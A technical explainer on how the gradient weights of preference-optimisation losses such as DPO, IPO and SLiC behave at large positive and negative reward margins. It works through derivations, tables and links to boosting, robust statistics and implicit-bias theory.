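# Gradient weights of preference-optimisation losses at extreme reward margins

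## Preference pairs, reward margins and the weight on each gradient

Preference optimisation is a late stage in training a language model, after the model has learned to predict text and usually after it has learned to follow instructions. A person, or another model acting as judge, compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training then shifts the model's probabilities towards the preferred responses and away from the rejected ones. Researchers have proposed many loss functions for this, and most of them move the model in the same direction on a given comparison and differ only in how strongly they move it. This strength, called the gradient weight, depends on how far the model has already moved on that comparison. The losses differ most when the model has moved very far in either the right or the wrong direction.

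### From comparisons to a reward margin

A preference pair is a prompt with a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l. The policy, π_θ, is the model being trained, with parameters θ. The probability it assigns to a response is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the policy from the start of training on pairs. All these probabilities depend on the prompt, which the formulas omit.

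The older way to use such pairs has two stages. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early version, in which people compared short clips of behaviour and a reward model learned scores that accounted for their choices. The link between scores and choices was the Bradley–Terry model, which resembles the Elo ratings of chess players. It makes the probability of a preference depend only on the gap between two rewards:

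P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of zero means an even chance, and a gap of 2 means about 88 per cent. In the second stage, reinforcement learning tunes the policy to maximise

E[r(y)] − β KL(π_θ, π_ref).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's, and the coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalises that divergence.

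Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the policy that solves the second stage exactly. Collecting the terms of the objective under one logarithm turns it into −β KL(π_θ, π_opt) + β log Z, with

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so π_opt is the best policy. Computing Z would take a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive. Solving for the reward, however, gives

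r(y) = β log[π_opt(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z,

and Z is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it drops out of r(y_w) − r(y_l). The Bradley–Terry model needs nothing but that difference. One can therefore put the trainable policy in place of π_opt and fit it to the comparisons directly, with its own log-ratios standing in for rewards. Two quantities come out of this. The log-ratio difference is

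ρ = log[π_θ(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − log[π_θ(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)],

which measures how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one since training began. The reward margin is x = βρ. DPO minimises −log σ(x), the logistic loss of ordinary binary classification.

The definition of x does not depend on the logistic function. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) wrote the general loss as f(βρ), averaged over pairs, where f can be any suitable classification loss. A hinge loss gives SLiC, and a squared loss gives IPO. They also proved that the argument about the skipped reward model still holds, because the policy that minimises f(βρ) is the optimal policy for whatever reward function minimises the same f on the same comparisons.

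That theorem concerns the global minimum, but Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that DPO training in practice ends far from its theoretical optimum. A loss's effect on a model therefore depends heavily on the steps it produces during training, and analysing those steps requires its gradient.

### The gradient of a pair

Take one pair, with loss f(x) and x = βρ. By the chain rule,

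∇f(x) = f′(x) ∇x = β f′(x) ∇ρ.

Next, separate the parts of ρ that depend on θ from the parts that do not:

ρ = [log π_θ(y_w) − log π_θ(y_l)] − [log π_ref(y_w) − log π_ref(y_l)].

The reference model is frozen, so the second bracket is a constant and its gradient is zero. This leaves

∇f(x) = β f′(x) [∇log π_θ(y_w) − ∇log π_θ(y_l)].

Define the gradient weight as w(x) = −f′(x), minus the slope of the loss. Gradient descent with learning rate η subtracts η times the gradient, so the update is

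θ ← θ + η β w(x) [∇log π_θ(y_w) − ∇log π_θ(y_l)].

When the weight is positive, the step follows the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability and goes against that of the rejected one. To first order, a small step on this pair alone changes ρ by η β w(x) ‖∇ρ‖². The squared norm cannot be negative, so a positive w(x) increases the margin and a negative one, called a reversed weight, decreases it. Tang and colleagues require f′(0) < 0 of every loss in their family, which is equivalent to w(0) > 0, so each of these losses increases the margin at the start of training.

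The bracketed term in the update does not depend on f. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, base their whole theory on this point, treating pairwise methods as a single direction multiplied by different functions of the margin. In their notation, β is part of the weight, and the margin is the policy's own log-ratio, without the reference model. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, also includes β in the slope but uses ρ as the margin.

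For DPO, f(x) = log(1 + e^(−x)), and differentiating gives

w(x) = e^(−x) / (1 + e^(−x)) = σ(−x) = 1 / (1 + e^x).

The weight is 1/2 at a margin of zero, larger on pairs where the policy has moved the wrong way and smaller where it has moved the right way. Rafailov and colleagues give this form in the main text of the DPO paper, and Lambert derives it line by line in the textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms*. An appendix to the DPO paper swaps the chosen and rejected responses inside the sigmoid. Taken literally, that version would put the most weight on the pairs the policy has already learned best, so the main text is the better guide for checking the algebra.

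Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version of their method without the gradient weight can make the language model degenerate.

At the first step the policy and the reference model are identical, so ρ and x are zero on every pair, and DPO gives every pair the same weight of 1/2. The slope of the loss with respect to ρ is then exactly −β/2. Kruzhilov measured the first gradients of DPO runs at several values of β and found them proportional to β to within about 2 per cent, consistent with the formula. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses training while the parameters stay close to this starting point. The margin of each pair is then nearly linear in the change of parameters, and DPO becomes a logistic regression in which each pair's features are its initial gradient. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, use a similar linear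 model, in which each pair moves the parameters along its own feature difference, with less weight as its margin grows.

### One pair in numbers

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected response −55, and after some training the policy gives them −58 and −59. A loss of this family needs only these four log-probabilities for the pair. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write new losses as code. Each candidate took the same four inputs and returned a single number.

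The chosen response has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 4, so ρ = 2 − (−4) = 6. At β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the margin is x = 0.6. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−0.6)) ≈ 0.44, down from 0.69 at the start, and the weight is 1 / (1 + e^0.6) ≈ 0.354. Multiplied by β, the weight gives a coefficient of 0.035, so the next step adds 0.035 η times the gradient of log π_θ(y_w) to the parameters and subtracts 0.035 η times the gradient of log π_θ(y_l). Both coefficients were 0.05 at the start of training, so this pair now moves the model about 30 per cent less, assuming its gradients are the same size as before.

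Equal coefficients can change the two log-probabilities by different amounts, because the changes also depend on the two gradients and how much they overlap. Lambert notes that DPO often lowers the log-probabilities of both responses, but lowers that of the rejected response more.

If ρ for the same pair reached 60, the margin would be 6 and the logistic weight 0.0025, about 1/200 of its starting value. If ρ fell to −60, the margin would be −6 and the weight 0.9975, about twice its starting value and close to its upper limit of 1. Another loss would give different weights at these two margins.

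### Negative margins and wrong rankings

A policy can get a pair wrong in two ways. In a negative-margin pair, x is below zero, which means the policy has moved towards the rejected response relative to the reference model. In a misranked pair, the policy gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. A pair can be one without being the other. Pair A below is the pair from the worked example at an earlier step of training, and pair B is a different pair.

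| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference log-probability, chosen and rejected | −60 and −55 | −50 and −58 |
| Policy log-probability, chosen and rejected | −59 and −57 | −52 and −57 |
| ρ | 3 | −3 |
| x at β = 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Logistic weight | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Sign of the margin | positive | negative |
| Ranking by the policy | wrong | right |

On pair A, the policy has moved in the right direction but has not yet overcome the reference model's preference for the rejected response. On pair B, it has moved in the wrong direction but still ranks the responses correctly because the reference model favoured the chosen one. DPO puts more weight on B. This is easy to miss because the DPO gradient is usually described as giving more weight to examples the model orders incorrectly. That description refers to the order of the implicit rewards, which are log-ratios to the reference model,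 so the order depends on x alone.

Chen and colleagues draw the same distinction between reward accuracy and ranking accuracy. They consider ranking accuracy more important in practice, since people sample text from the policy and not from its ratio to the reference model. They also derive the condition for a correct ranking. Let c be the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response minus that for the chosen one. The policy ranks the pair correctly once ρ reaches c, or equivalently once the DPO loss on the pair falls to −log σ(βc). For pair A, c is 5, so the margin has to reach only 0.5. If c were 50, the margin would have to reach 5, where the logistic weight is 0.0067, about one seventy-fifth of its starting value. A gap that large can occur without a gross error by the reference model. Because a log-probability is a sum over tokens, a chosen response much longer than the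 rejected one can produce such a gap by length alone.

Chen and colleagues found that DPO seldom closed these gaps. They trained Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on a public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. At the step with the lowest validation loss, the model correctly ranked fewer than 10 per cent of the training pairs it had initially misranked, although the loss had fallen steadily and most margins had widened. As Chen and colleagues stress, ranking accuracy is a poor measure of a model's quality, and a long, good answer can reasonably have a lower probability than a short, bad one. But the result shows that a large margin does not guarantee a correct ranking.

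### The two ends of the margin axis

The positive tail of a loss is the behaviour of w(x) as x goes to plus infinity, and the negative tail is its behaviour as x goes to minus infinity. Each tail is relevant to a different training failure.

Overfitting here means that training keeps widening the margins of pairs in the dataset after this has stopped helping on pairs outside it. Chen and colleagues place its onset where the validation loss starts to rise. The positive tail matters because, if the weight stays above zero there, the widening does not stop at any margin. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that when one response wins every comparison, the optimal DPO policy gives the other zero probability, however large β is.

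Learning on a pair stalls when the pair still needs correction but its weight is too small to change the parameters noticeably. This is called saturation. A loss whose weight returns to zero at large negative margins barely corrects the pairs on which the policy has moved furthest in the wrong direction. This is a flaw if those pairs are labelled correctly, but it protects the model from them if they are mislabelled.

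Saturation can also cause harm at large positive margins. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes how DPO can reach such a margin simply by lowering the probability of the rejected response. The weight shared by both responses then collapses, so the chosen response also stops receiving any signal, even if its own probability has not risen.

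## The weights of the standard losses and their limits

The logistic loss of DPO, the hinge loss of SLiC and the squared loss of IPO are older than language models. Tang and colleagues traced them to work on binary classification and listed three more losses from that literature that had no counterpart in preference optimisation at the time: the exponential, truncated quadratic and Savage losses. The gradient weights of the six losses lie between 0.25 and 2 at a margin of zero, but range from about 0.0001 to 22,000 at a margin of −10.

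### Losses borrowed from classification

A binary classifier gives each input a score and predicts the label +1 or −1 from the sign of that score. The label times the score is the classifier's margin, which is positive when the prediction is right. Tang and colleagues apply this setup to preferences. The input is a pair of responses, the score is the difference between their rewards, and the label records which response the annotator preferred. DPO replaces the reward difference with βρ, which makes the classifier's margin the reward margin x.

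Minimising a classifier's errors means minimising the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. This loss is flat on both sides of its jump at zero, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. Practical methods instead minimise a substitute loss with a usable slope. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) describes several well-known classifiers this way. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, logistic regression uses the logistic loss, and AdaBoost, an algorithm that combines many weak classifiers, uses the exponential loss.

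Tang and colleagues note that the original SLiC objective contains a supervised learning term as well as the hinge loss, but they leave that term out. The hinge weight therefore describes only the part of a SLiC update that contrasts the two responses.

### The six weights

The logistic weight, 1/(1 + e^x), approaches 1 as x goes to minus infinity and 0 as x goes to plus infinity, where it is close to e^(−x).

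The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − x), falls in a straight line up to x = 1 and is flat after that. Its weight is 1 below that point and 0 above it. At x = 1 the loss has a corner and no derivative, so software has to use some value from 0 to 1 as the weight.

The squared loss, (x − 1)², has slope 2(x − 1) and therefore weight 2(1 − x). The weight is linear in x. It grows without limit as x falls, reaches zero at x = 1 and is negative above that. A pair at a margin of 10 has a weight of −18, so the next step narrows its margin. This weight is nine times the size of the initial weight, which is 2 at a margin of 0.

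The truncated quadratic loss, max(0, 1 − x)², often called the squared hinge loss, equals the squared loss up to x = 1 and is zero afterwards. Its weight, 2 max(0, 1 − x), shrinks linearly to zero at x = 1, where the hinge weight jumps from 1 to 0. The exponential loss, e^(−x), equals its own weight.

The Savage loss, 1/(1 + e^x)², takes one more step. Let s = 1/(1 + e^x), which is also the logistic weight. Then f = s², and the derivative of s is −s(1 − s), so

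f′(x) = −2s²(1 − s) and w(x) = 2s²(1 − s) = 2e^x / (1 + e^x)³.

As x goes to minus infinity, s tends to 1 and 1 − s is close to e^x, so the weight is about 2e^x and tends to zero. As x goes to plus infinity, the weight is about 2e^(−2x), which tends to zero faster than the logistic weight does. The weight peaks between these limits at 8/27, or about 0.30, where s = 2/3 and x = −log 2 ≈ −0.69, only slightly on the wrong side of zero.

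| Loss | w(x) | Negative tail | Positive tail | x = −10 | x = −2 | x = 0 | x = 2 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 1/(1 + e^x) | constant, 1 | vanishing | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.000045 |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 1 if x < 1, 0 if x > 1 | constant, 1 | vanishing, 0 from x = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared (IPO) | 2(1 − x) | growing | growing and reversed | 22 | 6 | 2 | −2 | −18 |
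| Exponential | e^(−x) | growing | vanishing | 22,026 | 7.4 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.000045 |
| Truncated quadratic | 2 max(0, 1 − x) | growing | vanishing, 0 from x = 1 | 22 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Savage | 2e^x/(1 + e^x)³ | vanishing | vanishing | 0.000091 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.000000004 |

Multiplying a loss by a constant multiplies all its weights by that constant, which in plain gradient descent is equivalent to changing the learning rate. A fair comparison between rows therefore divides each weight by its value at a margin of zero. On that scale, a pair at a margin of −10 has twice the weight of a pair at zero under the logistic loss and the same weight under the hinge loss. It has 11 times the weight under the squared and truncated quadratic losses, and about 22,000 times the weight under the exponential loss, where one such pair would dominate any ordinary batch. Under the Savage loss, it has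 about 0.0004 times the weight.

Two pairs of rows are useful for experiments because the weights in each pair differ in only one tail. The logistic and exponential weights are nearly equal at large positive margins and differ at negative ones. The squared and truncated quadratic weights are identical up to x = 1 and differ beyond it. If training with the squared loss gave different results from training with the truncated quadratic, only the squared loss's reversed weight could be the cause.

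The losses are harder to tell apart when margins are close to zero. The ratio f″(0)/|f′(0)| measures how quickly a weight starts to fall, relative to its initial size, as the margin grows. It is 1/2 for the logistic and Savage losses and 1 for the squared, truncated quadratic and exponential losses. Tang and colleagues use this ratio to show that, while margins are small, a smooth loss with coefficient β behaves like the squared loss with β multiplied by the ratio. DPO at β = 0.1 therefore starts out much like IPO at β = 0.05. The approximation does not work for the hinge loss, whose weight is flat around zero. DPO and the Savage loss have the same ratio, so they would behave almost identically early in training, even though their weights behave in opposite ways at large negative margins.

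Tang and colleagues also sort the six losses by what happens at a large positive margin. Under the logistic, exponential and Savage losses, the margin keeps growing while the weight shrinks. Under the other three, the margin stops growing or decreases, so these losses constrain the policy more tightly at the same β. The paper gives the inequality for this second group as f′ ≤ 0, but it should be f′ ≥ 0 because the slope of these losses is zero or positive beyond x = 1, as the paper's verbal description implies.

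### Convexity and the negative tail

Only the Savage loss has a vanishing negative tail, and it is also the only one of the six that is not convex. A short proof connects the two facts. Let f be convex and differentiable, and take two margins a < b. A convex curve lies on or above each of its tangents, so

f(b) ≥ f(a) + f′(a)(b − a) and f(a) ≥ f(b) − f′(b)(b − a).

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling f(a) + f(b) leaves (f′(a) − f′(b))(b − a) ≤ 0. Since b − a is positive, f′(a) ≤ f′(b), which means w(a) ≥ w(b). The weight of a convex loss therefore never increases with the margin. At a corner, such as the one in the hinge loss, the same argument works with any line that touches the curve from below.

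For a convex loss, the weight at every negative margin is at least w(0). If w(0) is positive, the weight cannot tend to zero as the margin x goes to minus infinity, so it either stays constant or grows. A redescending loss, whose weight returns to zero in that limit, must therefore be non-convex.

The tangent at zero gives a related bound, f(x) ≥ f(0) + w(0)|x| for every negative x. A convex loss with a positive weight at zero therefore grows at least linearly as the margin becomes more negative, so it has no upper bound. At large positive margins, the weight of a convex loss that never falls below zero cannot stay above a positive constant, because the loss would eventually become negative. Its positive tail must be vanishing or reversed.

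The converse of the main result is false, because a non-convex loss can still have a constant or growing negative tail. The DiscoPOP loss, for example, is non-convex and has a constant negative tail.

Tang and colleagues list the Savage loss among convex losses and rely on convexity when they discuss the tails. The second derivative settles the matter:

f″(x) = 2s²(1 − s)(2 − 3s),

which is negative when s exceeds 2/3, that is, at every margin below −0.69. Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos, in *On the Design of Loss Functions for Classification*, introduced this loss in 2008 and stated outright that it is not convex. They wrote it as 1/(1 + e^(2v))², so the version used here stretches their margin by a factor of two, which has no bearing on convexity. The theorem of Tang and colleagues on optimal policies survives the error, because its proof substitutes the policy for the reward and never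 uses convexity.

Convexity was attractive in classification for computational reasons. Bartlett and colleagues point out that if a classifier's score is linear in its parameters, a convex loss makes the training objective convex, and efficient methods can find its minimum. A language model's log-probabilities are not linear in its parameters, so in preference optimisation a convex f gives this guarantee only approximately, and only while the parameters stay close to the reference model's. Giving up convexity in x therefore sacrifices less than it did for a linear classifier.

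### Weights in boosting and influence in robust statistics

Reading a loss as a set of weights on examples comes from boosting, which builds a strong classifier from a weighted vote of weak ones. *Additive Logistic Regression* (Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2000) sets out the steps of AdaBoost, the best-known form of boosting. All training examples start with equal weights. In each round the algorithm fits a weak classifier to the weighted data, measures its weighted error rate ε, multiplies the weight of every misclassified example by (1 − ε)/ε, and rescales the weights to sum to one. With an error rate of 20 per cent the factor is 4, so the misclassified examples go from a fifth of the total weight to half, and they have more influence on the next weak classifier.

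AdaBoost was not derived from a loss, but Friedman and colleagues showed that it amounts to minimising the average exponential loss one weak classifier at a time. If the score is half the weighted vote, an example with margin x has a weight proportional to e^(−x) after any number of rounds, which is minus the slope of the exponential loss at x. Friedman and colleagues also constructed LogitBoost, a boosting algorithm for the logistic loss.

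At about the same time, in *Boosting Algorithms as Gradient Descent*, Mason, Bartlett and colleagues extended the idea to any differentiable loss function of the margin. They treated each boosting round as a step of gradient descent, in which an example's weight is the slope of the loss at its margin divided by the sum of the slopes over all examples. The slope itself, with its sign changed, is w(x). Because of the division, the total weight in boosting stays the same even when every example has a large margin. Plain gradient descent on a preference loss does not rescale the weights, so a batch of saturated pairs produces a very small step.

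Mason and colleagues assumed that any sensible cost decreases with the margin, so that all weights are positive. IPO breaks that assumption for margins above 1. Their algorithm, DOOM II, used the cost 1 − tanh(λx), where λ sets the steepness. Its weight is largest at a margin of zero and approaches zero in both tails. They compared it with AdaBoost on nine standard datasets, some with 15 per cent of the labels corrupted. DOOM II generally had the lower test error, and its advantage was larger with noisy labels. AdaBoost had reduced the margins of correctly classified examples to improve those of the worst ones, while DOOM II had left examples with large negative margins where they were, which may explain its advantage.

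The same distinction appears in robust statistics, in the problem of estimating the centre of a sample when a few observations come from another distribution. One can define the centre as the point that minimises the sum of some function of the distances to the observations. Squaring the distances gives the mean. The derivative of the squared distance grows with distance, so a single outlier can move the mean arbitrarily far. Absolute distances give the median. Their derivative has the same size at every distance, so any single observation has a limited effect on the estimate, a property called bounded influence. Redescending estimators use a function whose derivative returns to zero at large distances, so very distant observations have almost no effect.

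In the negative tails shown in the table, the squared, truncated quadratic and exponential losses have unbounded weights, the logistic and hinge losses have bounded weights, and the Savage loss is redescending. Some statisticians reserve "redescending" for derivatives that reach exactly zero at a finite distance. The Savage weight only approaches zero, so it meets only the looser definition.

Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos designed the Savage loss with this tradition in mind. They blamed existing classifiers' sensitivity to outliers on the large penalties that convex losses impose at very negative margins. Here, σ(x) is the logistic model's probability that the annotator preferred the chosen response, and the Savage loss is (1 − σ(x))², the squared error of that probability when the right answer is 1. Since both numbers lie between 0 and 1, the squared error cannot exceed 1, so the loss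 levels off. On ten standard datasets with added outliers, a boosting algorithm based on the loss generally did better than AdaBoost and one of its variants at every level of contamination.

Later work treated the shape of the tail as a design choice. In *Boosting in the presence of outliers*, Li and Bradic (2015) studied how non-convex losses can make boosting robust and judged these losses by how the gradient diminishes in the tail.

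A vanishing or bounded weight is not always an advantage. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power*, used the same definition of the weight to analyse classifiers that learn to score positive examples above negative ones, and they reached a preference opposite to that of robust statistics. Of the logistic, exponential, squared, hinge and squared hinge losses, they favour the squared hinge, which is the truncated quadratic in the table. Its weight increases in proportion to the violation and is exactly zero on pairs with a sufficient margin. They consider the logistic weight too flat on the worst errors and the exponential weight too concentrated on them. They also found that when every pair in a batch falls short of the required margin, the hinge loss gives all of them the same weight, so the update reduces to the difference between two class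 averages and contains no information about which errors are worst. Preference training with a hinge loss starts in this state, with every pair at a margin of zero.

### The slope at zero

The tails matter only after training has moved some pairs far from zero. At the start, every margin is zero, so the gradient weight is set by the slope f′(0), which is negative for all six losses, as Tang and colleagues require. A full-batch gradient is therefore the same vector under each loss, multiplied by a constant between 0.25 and 2. At equal β and learning rate, the first steps have the same direction and differ in length by at most a factor of eight.

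By the same first-order argument as for a single pair, that step cannot lower the average of ρ over the dataset, but a pair whose gradient points against the average gradient can lose margin on the first step under any of these losses.

The same condition was used earlier in classification theory, where it concerns disagreement between labels. Suppose annotators compare responses A and B many times, and a share p prefer A. Let x be the margin of A over B. The comparisons won by A push x up with total weight p w(x), and those won by B push it down with total weight (1 − p) w(−x). At x = 0 the net push is (2p − 1) w(0), which points towards the majority's choice whenever w(0) is positive. If f is also convex, the expected loss p f(x) + (1 − p) f(−x) is convex too, so its minimum lies on the majority's side of zero.

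Bartlett and colleagues call a loss classification-calibrated if, for every p other than 1/2, the lowest expected loss with the wrong sign is strictly higher than the lowest expected loss overall. They proved that a convex loss has this property if and only if it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope there.

Their counterexample shows why differentiability matters. It uses a loss equal to e^(−2x) for x ≤ 0 and e^(−x) for x > 0, which is strictly convex and always decreasing, but whose weight drops from 2 just below zero to 1 just above. If 40 per cent of annotators prefer A, the correct margin for A is negative. At a slightly negative margin, the minority's comparisons have weight 2 and push the margin up with 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, while the majority's have weight 1 and push it down with only 0.6. At a slightly positive margin, the downward push is 1.2 and the upward push is 0.4. The margin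 so settles at exactly zero, and the model learns no preference between the two responses.

For non-convex losses, the slope at zero is not enough to establish calibration, so each loss must be checked separately. The Savage loss is calibrated because its expected value, p s² + (1 − p)(1 − s)², has a single minimum at s = 1 − p, where x = log(p/(1 − p)) has the right sign. Bartlett and colleagues also show that the loss 1 − tanh(kx), with k a positive constant, is calibrated. Its weight is the same at x and −x, so the pushes in the two directions balance only when p = 1/2. For any other p, the margin keeps moving towards the majority's choice without reaching a minimum.

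Calibration assumes that the model can represent any scoring function. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, prove that it gives no useful guarantee for the restricted classes of functions that neural networks represent. They consider a dataset with a single pair of responses so similar that every model in the class gives them almost the same score. A model that scores everything zero then has nearly the lowest possible loss but fails to rank the pair correctly. They propose a loss that requires a margin, which is larger for responses that differ more in meaning. The proof uses a worst case based on near-synonyms, where a wrong ranking does little harm. It weakens what a low loss formally guarantees but does not change the direction of the first step.

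If a pair's margin can move freely, the balance between opposing gradients also determines where training ends. When 80 per cent of annotators prefer A, the margin settles at log 4 ≈ 1.39 under the logistic and Savage losses, half that under the exponential loss, 0.6 under the squared and truncated quadratic losses, and 1 under the hinge loss. When all annotators prefer A, the margin settles at 1 under the squared loss and stops widening at 1 under the hinge and truncated quadratic losses, but it has no finite stopping point under the logistic, exponential and Savage losses.

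## Large positive margins and overfitting

The weights of the logistic, exponential and Savage losses shrink but never reach zero, so every step on an undisputed pair widens its margin slightly. Whether this does harm depends on how fast the margin grows, and this rate has an exact formula for a single pair.

### How fast one margin grows

A small step changes ρ by η β w(x) ‖∇ρ‖² and therefore changes x = βρ by η β² w(x) ‖∇ρ‖². Assume that ‖∇ρ‖² stays constant, and let t be the number of steps times η β² ‖∇ρ‖². For small steps the margin then follows

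dx/dt = w(x), with x = 0 at t = 0,

and the time it takes to reach a margin X is

t = ∫₀^X dx / w(x).

Under the logistic loss, 1/w(x) is 1 + e^x, which gives t = X + e^X − 1. When X is large, the exponential term dominates and X is close to log t, so the margin is about 6.9 at t = 1,000. A constant weight of 1 gives X = t, so the margin is 1,000 at t = 1,000. Under the hinge loss, X = t until the margin reaches 1, where it stops growing. Under the squared loss, X = 1 − e^(−2t), which approaches 1.

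| Loss | t = 1 | t = 10 | t = 100 | t = 1,000 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.44 | 2.18 | 4.57 | 6.90 | log t |
| Exponential | 0.69 | 2.40 | 4.62 | 6.91 | log t |
| Savage | 0.23 | 1.34 | 2.83 | 4.10 | ½ log t, plus a constant |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | stops at 1 |
| Squared | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | settles at 1 |
| Constant weight of 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | t |

The integral also shows that a continuous weight cannot bound the margin if it is positive at every margin, because the integral up to any finite X is then finite and the margin eventually passes X. If such a weight tends to zero as the margin grows, it only slows the growth. The squared loss bounds the margin because its weight shrinks in proportion to the distance left to 1, which makes the integral up to 1 infinite. The hinge loss bounds it because its weight is zero beyond 1.

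How fast the margin grows depends on how fast the weight vanishes. If the weight falls like e^(−ax), the margin is roughly (log t)/a, which is why the Savage margin grows half as fast as the logistic one. If the weight falls more slowly, like 1/(1 + x)², the margin grows like the cube root of t and reaches about 13.4 at t = 1,000.

Logarithmic growth is slow, since each further unit of margin takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before. But one unit of margin can correspond to a large change in the model. At β = 0.1, a margin of 6.9 means that ρ is 69, so the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected response's is about 10^30 times larger under the policy than under the reference model.

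### Many pairs at once

With many pairs, each step moves all the margins, so the pairs no longer follow separate equations. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues solved this problem for linear classifiers in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017). They assume the data are linearly separable, meaning that some parameter vector gives every example a positive margin.

Their proof that no finite minimum exists takes the inner product of the loss gradient with a separating vector. This gives a sum over examples in which each term is the slope of the loss, which is always negative, times a positive number. The sum is therefore negative, so the gradient cannot be zero at any finite parameters. Gradient descent with a small enough step still drives the gradient towards zero, which it can do only by sending every margin to infinity.

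Soudry and colleagues then found the form of the growth. After t steps the parameters are

θ(t) = θ̂ log t + r(t),

where θ̂ is the shortest vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1, and the remainder r(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The smallest margins therefore grow like log t, as for a single pair, and the others grow proportionally faster. The loss falls like 1/t. The theorem covers smooth, decreasing losses with an exponential positive tail, among them the logistic and exponential losses. It leaves out the Savage loss, because it requires a weight that does not vanish at very negative margins.

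*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the result as a split between scale and direction, in which the length of the parameter vector diverges while its direction converges. The scale is mostly harmless for a classifier, because only the sign of the score decides the prediction. In preference optimisation, however, the margin is a log-ratio of probabilities, so doubling every margin moves the policy further from the reference model and changes the text it generates, even though the order of the implicit rewards stays the same.

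The same growth can raise the validation loss without changing how the model orders the held-out pairs. Suppose the limiting direction θ̂ gives one held-out pair a negative margin of −c. Its margin then falls like −c log t and its logistic loss grows like c log t, while the loss on a correctly ordered pair can only shrink to zero. Soudry and colleagues use this kind of analysis to explain why longer training can keep improving a classifier while its validation loss rises. A rising validation loss is therefore weaker evidence of damage for a classifier than for a policy.

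It is less certain how far the theorem applies to a language model. Near the start of training, DPO behaves like a logistic regression on the pairs' initial gradients. A model with billions of parameters and a dataset of tens of thousands of pairs will usually satisfy the separability condition, unless the same pair appears with both labels. However, the linear approximation weakens as the parameters move, and they have to move far to reach large margins, so the logarithm is only a guide to the shape of the growth.

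Changing the learning rate does not alter that shape. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) extends the analysis to any constant step size η, even one large enough to make the loss oscillate. Along the limiting direction, the parameters grow at least as fast as

(log t)/γ + log(ηγ²/2)/γ,

where γ is the largest margin that a parameter vector of length 1 can give to all the examples. A learning rate ten times as high adds 2.3/γ to this bound once and leaves the coefficient of log t alone.

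The slowdown from a vanishing weight protects a policy only as long as the optimiser does not cancel it, for example by raising the step size during training. Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied linear models with the exponential loss. They found that the distance to the best separating direction shrinks like 1/log t with a fixed step size, but like (log t)/√t with aggressive steps that make up for the vanishing gradient. Soudry and colleagues add that adaptive methods such as Adam, which rescale the gradient, converge to a different direction.

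### One label per pair

If annotators disagree about a pair, the opposing labels stop the margin from growing. When a share p of them prefer response A, A's margin x settles where the opposing gradient weights, p w(x) and (1 − p) w(−x), are equal.

For the logistic loss, the opposing pushes balance when p/(1 + e^x) = (1 − p)/(1 + e^(−x)), which simplifies to e^x = p/(1 − p), so the best margin is log(p/(1 − p)). For the squared loss, they balance when 2p(1 − x) = 2(1 − p)(1 + x), so the best margin is 2p − 1. For the hinge loss, both weights are 1 between −1 and 1, so the net push throughout that range is 2p − 1, which moves the margin to +1 if p > 1/2 and to −1 if p < 1/2. Those are the best hinge margins, because past them only the minority's labels have any weight, and they push the margin back. At p = 1/2, every margin between −1 and 1 is equally good.

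| Share preferring A | Logistic | Squared | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.998 | 1 |
| 1 | no limit | 1 | 1 |

The logistic margin is the log-odds of the preference, which in the Bradley–Terry model is the difference in reward. This is an advantage when labels are plentiful, because the hinge loss discards the strength of the preference and the squared loss compresses it. But the logistic margin is extremely sensitive near certainty. Increasing agreement from 99 to 99.9 per cent raises it by 2.3, slightly more than increasing agreement from 50 to 90 per cent does.

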